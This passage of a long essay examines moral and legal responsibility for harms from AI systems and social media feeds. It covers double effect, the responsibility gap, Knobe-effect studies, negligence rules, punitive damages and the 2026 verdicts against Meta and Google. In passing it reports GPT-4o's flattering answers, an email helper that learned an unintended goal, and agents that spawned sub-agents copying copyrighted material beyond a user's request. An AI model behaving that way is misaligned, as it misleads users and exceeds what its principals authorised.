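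Both companies therefore let in evaluators on their own, but left the speed of development to a future agreement. This is consistent with the defence, since letting in evaluators sets a company back much less than stopping development. It also weakens any claim that they are merely helpless. People who believe that everyone should slow down, and that only a common rule can make this happen, have a strong reason to work for that rule. They should support one that would cost their own company money, and let others check that they are obeying it. A company that uses the defence in public but lobbies against binding limits in private is helping to maintain the situation it uses as an excuse.

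When companies ask for a rule also matters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right, companies that wait until a danger is obvious before asking for a rule will probably get it too late. Quartz observed that an earlier essay, in which he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", also reads as a positioning statement. His motives are open to question, but a rule that binds all companies equally can be good whatever its supporters hope to gain.

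### The problem of many hands

The difficulty of assigning responsibility for such harm is usually called the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming the person at the top is unfair if that person had little control, and blaming the whole organisation can let every individual in it escape blame.

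Thompson proposed holding individuals responsible for what they contributed, unless they acted under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. One person's responsibility does not shrink because others also contributed. If two guards each leave a door unlocked, neither is less responsible for the burglary because of the other. On this view, whoever chose a selling program that ignored prices is responsible for that choice, and Sarao is responsible for his bluffs. The high-frequency traders are harder to blame, since they were doing what they did every day. If everyone's contribution is as ordinary as theirs, individual faults explain little of the harm.

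Another answer is to hold the organisation itself responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this for groups that can form judgments and act on them, partly because a group's position may differ from its members' positions. Suppose three directors agree to withdraw a product only if it is doing harm and withdrawing it would reduce that harm.

| | Is it doing harm? | Would withdrawal help? | Withdraw? |
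|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board votes by majority to accept both reasons for withdrawing the product and then to keep it on sale. No single director holds that combination of views, so it makes sense to demand an explanation from the company. The same approach works when knowledge is scattered inside a company such as X Corp, but not for the forty chatbot makers or the stock market of 2010, which as groups had no board and took no vote.

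In 1970, the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a random collection of people, such as strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger attack another, can be responsible for failing to organise themselves when it is obvious that they should. By this reasoning, AI companies have a duty, even before any agreement exists between them, to help create a way to make decisions for all of them, such as a standards body, a treaty or a regulator.

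One objection is that when everyone shares a duty, each can easily leave it to the others, so it should fall most heavily on those who could start an institution. Two large AI companies can do far more than forty hobbyists, and governments can do more than either, especially where competition law makes companies wary of private agreements to slow down.

The five-second pause in Chicago is a modest example of what such an institution can do. The exchange had decided beforehand that everyone would have to stop trading if prices moved too far too fast, without knowing which traders would cause trouble on 6 May or why.

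## Moral responsibility for unforeseen and accepted harm

When many people contribute to a harm, it can seem that nobody is to blame. AI makers have two other defences, which they can use even when one company plainly caused the harm. They can say that they did not foresee it, or that they foresaw and accepted it but did not intend it. Both defences succeed only in some cases.

### "We didn't know"

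The defence from ignorance is a short argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what they did and were aware of what it would do.
2. The makers were not aware that their system would do this harm.
3. So they are not to blame for it.

Most philosophers accept something like the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls its two parts the control condition and the epistemic (knowledge-related) condition. In its main example, John presses a button on a wall that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him, though this may depend on why he thought so.

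A person can be aware of a harm without being certain of it. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man, Dorfman, who poisons his wife's tea with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman believed the arsenic was real but had no good reason to, so strictly speaking he did not know that he was poisoning her. He is just as much to blame as if he had known. Partly for reasons like this, philosophers tend to define foresight as true belief rather than knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. A company that correctly believed its product was harming people can't excuse itself by saying its evidence was weak.

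### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines that learn also take control away from their makers. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts with ordinary objects. A woman who burns down her house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions, whether written or generally understood, transfer control of a device from the manufacturer to the user, because the user then knows what it will do.

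Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after delivery. Suppose an office lift adapts to the building's traffic, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Through no fault of her own, she misses a meeting, and her company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't predict the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Its engineers couldn't have found the problem by reading the program, because a neural network does not store what it has learned as a list of rules. They also couldn't have removed all such mistakes in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

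Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be justly held responsible for what it did. He also thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so there will be more and more harm that nobody is responsible for. He calls this the responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument is fairly convincing for a single delay but much less so for a pattern of them. Suppose the manufacturer's lifts make 20,000 trips a day in each of 5,000 buildings, and one trip in a million strands somebody. Nobody can predict who will be stranded tomorrow, but the manufacturer can expect about 100 cases a day, and usually between 80 and 120 if the cases are independent. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a particular machine will work. But harm to a society depends mostly on totals, which are often easier to predict than single events.

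How much this helps depends on how specific foresight has to be. Some philosophers think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed Mary might break her arm. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The looser standard is more sensible for makers. Under the stricter one, a company could release a product it expected to injure thousands of people and avoid blame because it had guessed the wrong injury.

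Matthias admits in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. This matters more than he suggests, because people control the decision to release a product even when they can't control everything it does afterwards. OpenAI could not predict every flattering answer that GPT-4o would give in April 2025, but it chose the reward signals and the tests, decided to launch the update, and restored the previous version within days. Matthias answers that there may be no safer machine to sell. That may be true of another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a village with no pathologist, but it isn't true of a social media feed, because the company can show posts in date order.

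*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. One of Matthias's own cases supports the second point. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and the public bears the cost. This is fair if the public chose the project and shares in its benefits. It would be much less fair if a company kept the profits from a risky product and left strangers to bear the losses. The company might then owe them an explanation and some compensation, even if it did not deserve blame.

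### When ignorance is the makers' own fault

The makers may truthfully say they didn't know, and still be to blame for not knowing. In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith introduced the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that later leaves a person unaware that they are acting wrongly. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet without reading it, that was his benighting act, and it led to the treadmill accident. The company behind the Cynical Email Helper failed to ask users how they felt about their email, and that benighting act led to years of harmful suggestions.

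Most philosophers think that culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance that is a person's own fault, does not fully excuse what the person does because of it. A few disagree, and would blame people only for failing to find out. Suppose two companies skip the same safety check. The first company's product turns out to be harmless, but the second's ruins a million people's sleep. If companies are to blame only for skipping the check, both are equally to blame. If they are also to blame for the result, the second is much more to blame, even though the companies differ only in luck. It seems reasonable to criticise both equally for their carelessness, but to expect the second to do far more for the people it harmed.

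### Must blame start with a knowing fault?

Rosen and another philosopher, Michael Zimmerman, argue that culpable ignorance is much rarer than most people think. Their argument has four premises:

- Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance is their own fault.
- People can't choose their beliefs at will, so ignorance is their fault only if it results from something they did or failed to do earlier, and for which they are to blame.
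- They are to blame for that earlier failure only if they consciously believed at the time that it was wrong, all things considered. Otherwise they were acting out of ignorance then too, and the search for a fault has to go back another step.
- All this applies to ignorance of right and wrong as well as to ignorance of facts.

If the premises are true, all blame begins with somebody doing what they consciously believe to be wrong. Rosen adds that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to tell when this has happened.

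Under this argument, the makers of the email helper would probably not be to blame, because they thought counting sent replies was good enough and never consciously decided to do wrong. The argument would also excuse an executive who sincerely believed that his users' distress didn't matter, unless he had earlier refused to question this belief while knowing he ought to. Even people who deliberately stayed ignorant would be to blame only if they thought it was wrong not to look.

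Critics have attacked each of the premises. One objection is that a belief can influence what people do without their consciously thinking about it. A woman who goes to the park for a break from work may also be going because she knows it is pleasant there, even if that isn't on her mind. In the same way, a programmer can know that releasing untested software is wrong while thinking only about Friday's deadline. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking about the morality of what they do. Alexander Guerrero argues that people can also be to blame for doing something when they are unsure whether it is wrong.

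FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), argues that people can be to blame even if they never knowingly did wrong. He thinks they are responsible for their ignorance if they had the ability and opportunity to learn better but failed to because of a vice such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who believes his methods are permissible. Neil Levy objects that it is unreasonable to expect Mr. Potter to re-examine his views, because he sees no reason to.

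Other philosophers think that ignorance of right and wrong does not excuse people, even when they are not at fault for it. Elizabeth Harman defends a view of this kind in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). An ancient slaveholder who beat a slave showed contempt for him, whatever he had learned to believe about slavery. On this view, the executive who thinks his users' distress doesn't matter is to blame because he cares so little about them.

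George Sher goes further, arguing that people can be to blame even for an innocent lapse of memory. In his example, a mother, Alessandra, leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. An unexpected dispute there keeps her busy for hours, she forgets the dog, and it is unconscious when she gets back. Alessandra meant no harm, and leaving the dog for a few minutes was not wrong. Sher thinks she is still to blame because she could and should have remembered the dog.

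Companies are best judged by what they should and could have known. A company can hire someone to look for its blind spots, even if Levy is right that Mr. Potter can't see his own. A company with a billion users and a research budget could and should have checked whether its email software was making people anxious, though three hobbyists might not have been able to.

Rosen thinks it is unfair to blame people who, through no fault of their own, see no strong moral reason against what they are doing. This is a good reason to be careful about condemning individual programmers, but a much weaker reason to avoid telling a company that its checks were inadequate. Philosophers still disagree about when ignorance excuses, and Robichaud's 2025 review of Zimmerman's book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (2022) mentions several prominent rival accounts. But a company that skipped an obvious and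 affordable check can escape blame only if the correct account sets very demanding conditions for blame.

### "We didn't mean to"

Makers who accepted a harm can't say that they were unaware of it. Their defence is different:

1. It is worse to aim at a harm, as a goal or as a means, than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect.
2. The makers foresaw the harm but did not aim at it.
3. So what they did was less wrong than doing the harm on purpose, and perhaps not wrong at all.

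The best-known version of this argument is the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who thought people may kill an attacker if they aim only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. Modern philosophers often compare two bomber pilots who will kill the same number of civilians. One aims to kill them to weaken the enemy's resolve. The other aims to destroy a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. Supporters of the doctrine think the first pilot acts wrongly and the second may be acting permissibly.

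In a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, someone may do a thing that has both a good and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions:

- The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

*Double Effect, Principle or Doctrine of* explains that recent versions usually reduce the doctrine's conditions to two: the person must not intend the harm, either as an end or as a means, and must have a proportionate reason for causing it. Many philosophers also expect the person to keep the harm as small as possible. Michael Walzer argues that this includes accepting some extra risk or giving up some of the benefit.

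### A profitable feed that damages public debate

Suppose a social media company must consider the 40 million adults in its country, including those who don't use its product. It ranks posts by how long they will keep people reading, and its own research shows that this ranking makes political debate more hostile and less truthful.

Ranking posts is not wrong in itself, and the company intends to make money rather than to damage debate. It is harder to say whether the damage is a means to the profit. The company uses anger to keep people reading, but it would earn just as much if angry readers went on trusting one another and believing true things. The anger is therefore a means, while the lost trust and false beliefs are side effects. Philosophers have not agreed on how to separate a means from a harm so closely tied to it, a difficulty they call the problem of closeness. If the damage is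 treated as a side effect, the case depends on whether the company has a proportionate reason for accepting it.

Suppose the current ranking gives the company and its users $100 million a year more in profit and enjoyment than showing posts in date order, and that the 40 million adults would pay an average of $1.50 each per year to be rid of the damage. A milder ranking would keep $70 million of that gain and do a fifth of the damage.

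| | Gain over date order | Damage | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ranking | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Milder ranking | $70 million | $12 million | $58 million |

The current ranking does more good than harm compared with date order. But switching to the milder version would cost the company $30 million and spare the public $48 million of damage, so if the company refuses, it fails to keep the harm as small as it reasonably could. Real damage to public debate is very hard to price, but if adults would pay more than $2.50 each to avoid it, it would outweigh the whole gain, and the current ranking would not be justified even without the milder alternative. At $5 each, the damage would total $200 million. This comparison favors the company because it treats a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar of harm to the public.

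Suppose that a public health agency uses the same ranking during an epidemic. The ranking saves 3,000 lives by keeping people reading long enough to see urgent warnings, and no less harmful method would do this. It damages debate just as much as the company's ranking does, and the agency's act and intentions meet the other conditions just as well as the company's do. The agency's ranking is much easier to defend because saving those lives is a much better reason than the company's.

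A company can't justify a harm just by showing that the harm was unintended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example. Some people think a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain even if it will shorten the patient's life, but nobody thinks a doctor may give a lethal dose for the pain of kidney stones, although the intention to relieve pain is the same.

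### Does intention matter at all?

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, have the more basic objection that a bad motive can't make an act impermissible. Suppose a hostile government buys the feed and ranks posts to make citizens stop trusting one another, and this causes the same loss of trust as the company's ranking for profit. On their view, both owners have acted wrongly if the damage outweighs the benefits, and if it doesn't, the government's motive is no reason to call its ranking impermissible.

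One reply is that intentions affect what people do next. If citizens began to trust one another again, the government would adjust the ranking to stop them. The company would not interfere as long as they kept reading, and might even be pleased. So someone who aims at a harm is usually more dangerous than someone who causes it as a side effect. A consequentialist can agree with this, since it is about future results. But the reply is a weak defense of a company that has turned down a cheap way to reduce the damage, because from the public's point of view that company behaves rather like one that wants the damage to continue.

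Warren Quinn gave a different reply, based on how people may treat one another. He thought that harming people takes a stronger justification when the planner deliberately involves them in a plan that works through their involvement, even if the harm itself is of no use to the planner. On his view, the company needs a stronger justification for harming its users than for harming people who never use the feed, whom it harms only indirectly. It involves its users directly in what harms them, because it deliberately shows them posts that hold their attention and sells that attention.

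These replies give some reason to think that an accepted harm is less wrong than the same harm done on purpose. The difference is largest when the makers are really trying to avoid the harm, and small when they would give up nothing to reduce it. Even at its largest, the difference cannot justify doing great harm for a small benefit.

### How people judge accepted harm

Many people consider a foreseen harm intentional even when it is only a side effect. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. In one version of the story, the chairman hears that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. He says that he doesn't care about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. Of those who read this version,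 82% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the program helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little about that. Only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally.

Knobe found a similar difference when he asked 42 people about an army lieutenant who gave an order caring only about capturing a hill. If soldiers died as a result, 77% said the lieutenant had intentionally put them in danger. If the order happened to save them, 30% said he had intentionally taken them out of danger. Across the two experiments, people gave the leaders who caused harm an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and those who helped 1.4 out of 6 for praise.

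The result also holds outside the group surveyed in the park. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The difference was even larger, with 90.5% saying that he harmed the environment intentionally and 7.5% saying that he helped it intentionally. It was about 11 percentage points larger among managers, who might have been expected to sympathise with him, and about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants. These group comparisons were exploratory, so other researchers need to check them.

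The German study also shows that people can blame someone for a harm without calling it intentional. The 110 people who said the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally still rated his blame at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (no blame) to 6 (the most severe blame). Those who called the harm intentional gave an average of 5.3. Saying that a harm was unintended may therefore reduce the public's anger, but it will not remove it.

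People judge organisations in much the same way. *The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) replaced the chairman with a board of directors. When the program harmed the environment, 97% said the board did the harm intentionally, but when the program helped the environment, only 21% said the board helped intentionally. In another version, every director personally opposed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the board approved it in the company's interest, and 76% still said the board had done the harm intentionally. In a further experiment with 411 people, the blame or praise the board received did not differ significantly between directors who had supported the program and directors who had opposed it. Many people evidently think a company can be to blame for a decision none of its directors wanted.

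### Why a majority verdict doesn't settle the matter

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. People may first decide that the chairman did wrong and then describe his action to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a workman. People may be more inclined to say that the driver intended the death if the aim was to save a rare wildflower than if it was to save five other workmen. If so, it is circular to argue that a harm was wrong because it was intentional. Similarly, investigators who use Critch and Russell's tree may classify a Type 4 harm as Type 5 because they are angry with a company, without any evidence that the company wanted the harm.

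People might instead say "intentionally" to avoid seeming to excuse the chairman. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported evidence for this. People given the option tended to agree with a statement that he deserved blame and had harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally. Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. In one, 54 people could first blame the chairman in a separate answer, and they still tended to say that he had harmed the environment intentionally. In another, half of 50 people agreed with both a statement that he did it intentionally and a statement that he did not. Perhaps they were using the word in two senses, one for what he aimed at and one for what he knowingly did.

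Even if researchers agreed on the explanation, they could not use it to decide how wrong the chairman's decision was. Knobe himself warned that ordinary language is not the final authority on whether a side effect is intentional, and Michael and Szigeti accept that most people may be wrong about groups. The story also leaves out the facts that matter most for proportionality: how large the profit was, how badly the environment suffered, and whether the company could have avoided the damage cheaply. And the chairman announces that he doesn't care, which real executives rarely do. The experiments are a good guide to how the public will react when a company says it never meant any harm, but the company's critics still have to show that it acted wrongly.

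### Blame, excuses and what makers owe

The makers of an AI system can owe something to the people it harmed even when they are not to blame. A careful driver may be unable to avoid hitting a child who runs out from behind a parked van. He is not to blame for the accident, but it would be wrong of him to drive away. Makers also usually know more than anyone else about how their system works and have often made money from it, so they are well placed to repair the damage. How much a court can order them to pay is a separate question of legal fault.

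Makers with an excuse did something wrong but do not deserve blame for it, while makers with a justification did nothing wrong. An accepted harm usually needs a justification, because the makers foresaw it and cannot claim ignorance as an excuse.

| Type of harm | What the makers could be blamed for | What would excuse or justify them | What they owe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, diffuse | Taking part when they could see the combined effect, or obstructing a common rule | No check they could reasonably have made would have revealed how the systems would combine | Sharing records with investigators, changing their own system, and supporting a common rule |
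| Type 2, bigger than expected | Ignoring signs that far more people might use the system, or might use it differently | Such wide use or influence was very unlikely on the evidence they had, and they acted once they noticed it | Limiting or withdrawing the system, and warning everyone who has a copy |
| Type 3, worse than expected | Trusting a poor measure of success, or skipping a check they could afford | Careful testing would not have found the problem | Correcting the system, explaining what went wrong, and helping the people it harmed |
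| Type 4, accepted side effect | Imposing a harm without a good enough reason, or failing to reduce it | A justification: the benefits clearly outweighed the harm, and no reasonable precaution would have made it smaller | Compensating those who bore the cost, even if the decision was justified, and continuing to look for ways to reduce the harm |
| Types 5 and 6, intended | Aiming at the harm as well as causing it | Very little, apart from extreme coercion or, for a state, proportionate self-defence | Stopping, repairing the damage as fully as possible, and accepting punishment |

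## Legal liability after the harm

Courts sometimes make people or companies pay for harms that were not their fault. They also distinguish more degrees of fault than there are in Critch and Russell's taxonomy.

### Grades of fault

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many US states have used for their criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind:

- **Purpose:** the person aims at the harm.
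- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the harm is practically certain.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- **Negligence:** the person should have been aware of such a risk but was not.

Tort law, the part of civil law that deals with injuries, distinguishes grades of fault, and most claims over accidents are about negligence. Under strict liability, the grade of fault doesn't matter. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for any neighbours' windows it breaks, however careful it was.

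| Type of harm | Closest legal grade | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, diffuse | Often none | Each maker may have acted reasonably |
| Types 2 and 3, bigger or worse than expected | Negligence, or no fault | Both types include careless makers and careful ones |
| Type 4, accepted side effect | Knowledge or recklessness | A maker with a good enough reason is not reckless |
| Types 5 and 6, intended | Purpose | States are often immune from lawsuits |

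Type 4 fits the law worst when there are many victims. American tort law treats people as intending a harm if they are substantially certain that their act will cause it, even as a side effect. But the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many judges, limits this rule to harm to a particular person or to someone in a small group in one place. Without this limit, every car maker would count as intentionally injuring its customers. The limit is sensible for cars, but it also means that a company that knows its chatbot will make 50,000 of its half a billion users ill could face only a claim for recklessness or negligence.

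Deliberate ignorance is easier for the law to handle. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. X-corp might still avoid liability, because it isn't clear that anyone there believed harm was highly probable.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, also make it hard to assign liability. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user didn't ask for that, the developer can say it sells a general tool, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how the agent works, treating its goals as evidence of what people intended, its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and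 its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were. The safeguards seem the best evidence, because developers choose them. An agent's goals are weaker evidence of intent, since a system can learn to pursue something nobody wanted, as the email helper did.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents that hire people online to do separate parts of a crime. If no worker knows the whole plan and the user gave only a lawful instruction, perhaps nobody has the state of mind that the crime requires. Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers when the risk is common knowledge, and for developers when there is public harm or a systemic risk. Strict liability would apply without that state of mind, but it is easier to justify for fines than for prison sentences.

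### When a precaution is owed

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly at fault because nobody was on board when it broke loose in New York Harbor. He reasoned that the answer depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of taking precautions. An owner who doesn't take the precautions is negligent if B is less than P times L.

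Suppose the makers of the email helper should have foreseen a 2% chance that it would cause $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. If a $6 million survey of users would have removed the whole risk, they were negligent not to run it.

Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so B should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. If the survey cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5%, it reduces the expected loss by $7.5 million and is still worth its cost. A further $2 million test that cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.3% reduces the expected loss by only $1 million. The makers are not required to run that test, even though it costs less than the $2.5 million expected loss that remains after the survey.

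L, the size of the loss, includes everybody's losses. A maker that compares only its own gain with the likely penalty leaves these out. P, the probability of the loss, is much harder to estimate. If one engineer puts the chance of damage at 0.1% and another at 5%, the expected loss ranges from $500,000 to $25 million, and the survey could be a waste of money or an obvious duty. Hindsight bias is also likely to raise jurors' estimates of P.

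Strict liability avoids the argument about P in court, because the company pays regardless of the precautions it took. It also affects which products companies launch. After the survey, an expected loss of $2.5 million remains. Under a negligence rule, users bear that loss, so the company gains by launching a product that earns it $1 million. Under strict liability, the company bears the loss and would do better to drop the product. This is a strong argument for strict liability when a technology stays dangerous even with careful precautions. However, a company that sells a useful medical system receives only part of the value it creates for patients, so making the company pay for every injury could keep a good product off the market.

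### Why damages may have to exceed the harm

Many victims never sue, because they don't realise what hurt them or can't prove it. If a company is held liable in only a share p of cases, and damages equal the harm h, its expected payment per case is only ph. Damages have to be h/p for the expected payment to equal the harm.

If the harm is $100 million and p = 1/4, the company expects to pay $25 million, so it would not spend $60 million to prevent the harm. If damages were $400 million, it would expect to pay $100 million and would spend the $60 million.

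The formula assumes that the company can't change p. If it could reduce p to 1/8 by keeping fewer records, it would save $12.5 million when damages are $100 million, but $50 million when they are $400 million. Larger damages therefore need to come with separate penalties for hiding or destroying evidence.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Since a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts make AI developers pay before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can award compensation for, and the same conduct also risked a catastrophe too large to insure, the developer would pay punitive damages for that risk. Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. He also argues for strict liability for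 developing and releasing the most dangerous systems, and for compulsory insurance.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 0.1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. If the same conduct is also likely to cause ten smaller accidents, a court could add $1.9 billion to the damages in each to cover the remaining $19 billion.

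This partly answers the objection that no company could pay for a catastrophe, because the company pays in instalments while it still exists. But courts can charge these instalments only if smaller accidents, caused by the same kind of failure, happen before the catastrophe. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the risk were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the extra payment would be $190 million per case instead of $1.9 billion, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

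The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. Punitive damages of $1.9 billion for an accident with $10 million in compensation would be 190 times that compensation. In 2007 the Court ruled that jurors may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. A tax on dangerous systems would avoid both limits, though someone would still have to estimate the risk.

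### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

In March 2026, two juries reached verdicts against social media companies a day apart. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the Los Angeles case of Kaley, a 20-year-old who said she had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from 11. Her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications made the apps hard for a child to stop using, and that this had worsened her depression and body dysmorphia. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the total, $4.2 million, to Meta.

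The companies pointed out that Kaley's medical file recorded abuse and that her therapist had never noted social media as a cause of her problems. But the jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in those problems, not whether the apps were their only cause.

The two halves of the award, compensation and punitive damages, required different findings about knowledge. A company can be negligent about a danger it should have noticed but didn't, so the compensation could have been for a harm that was worse than expected. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. The $3 million in punitive damages therefore required something much closer to an accepted side effect. The evidence included a Meta memo showing that 11-year-olds were four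 times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

The formula h/p justifies doubling the compensation if half of such cases end in liability, though nothing suggests that the jury did this calculation. A single payment of $4.2 million is trivial for Meta. But The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026) reports more than 3,000 similar cases against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, and paying the same amount in each would cost Meta about $12.6 billion.

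In the other case, New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that jurors found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The state's consumer law covers misleading statements that a company makes knowingly, but New Mexico's highest court has long read "knowingly" to include statements that the company should have found out were misleading. The penalties, however, require wilful conduct.

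### Appeals, later trials and settlements

Meta and Google asked for a new trial in Los Angeles, relying partly on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. She held that the law doesn't address a company's own design choices, and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content (CNA, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). Meta appealed in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube did the same (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

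In August a New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that traditionally covers acts such as polluting a river or blocking a road. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he compared Meta's effects on children to factory smoke, which spreads and becomes a "common, societal burden". But Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he thought Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. Kuhl had allowed a jury to award damages over those same features. Appeals courts may have to decide whether a company can owe money for a design that judges cannot order it to change. Meta said it would appeal this ruling too.

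Also in August, 29 states went to trial against Meta in federal court, seeking up to $1.4 trillion. Meta's lawyers had argued that the claims should fail because the standard manual of mental disorders does not list social media addiction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). The two sides settled in the second week, so no jury decided the point. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) says that Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, though some later reports say $18 billion. Meta denied the allegations. At $17 billion, the average yearly payment would be less than 3% of Meta's roughly $60 billion profit in 2025.

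The terms of the settlement may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, the limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. This offers a practical way out of the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that fears losing teenagers to its rivals can accept a weak rule on its own and agree to a stronger one that applies only if they accept similar rules.

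Meta also settled with two teenagers whose cases had reached a second Los Angeles trial in October, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). These settlements give the plaintiffs a certain outcome but don't establish what Meta knew.

### Suits over chatbots

The lawsuits against chatbot makers have produced some settlements and early rulings, but most of what the public has read about them is still allegation.

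Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and its partner Google settled suits by the families of Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta, two teenagers who had killed themselves. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* notes that the companies did not admit liability or disclose the terms. In May 2025, before the settlement, the judge in Setzer's case had let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Her ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused Setzer's death, because a judge deciding whether claims can go ahead assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

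*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have also rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. That seems reasonable, since a chatbot's words come from the company's own system rather than from another user.

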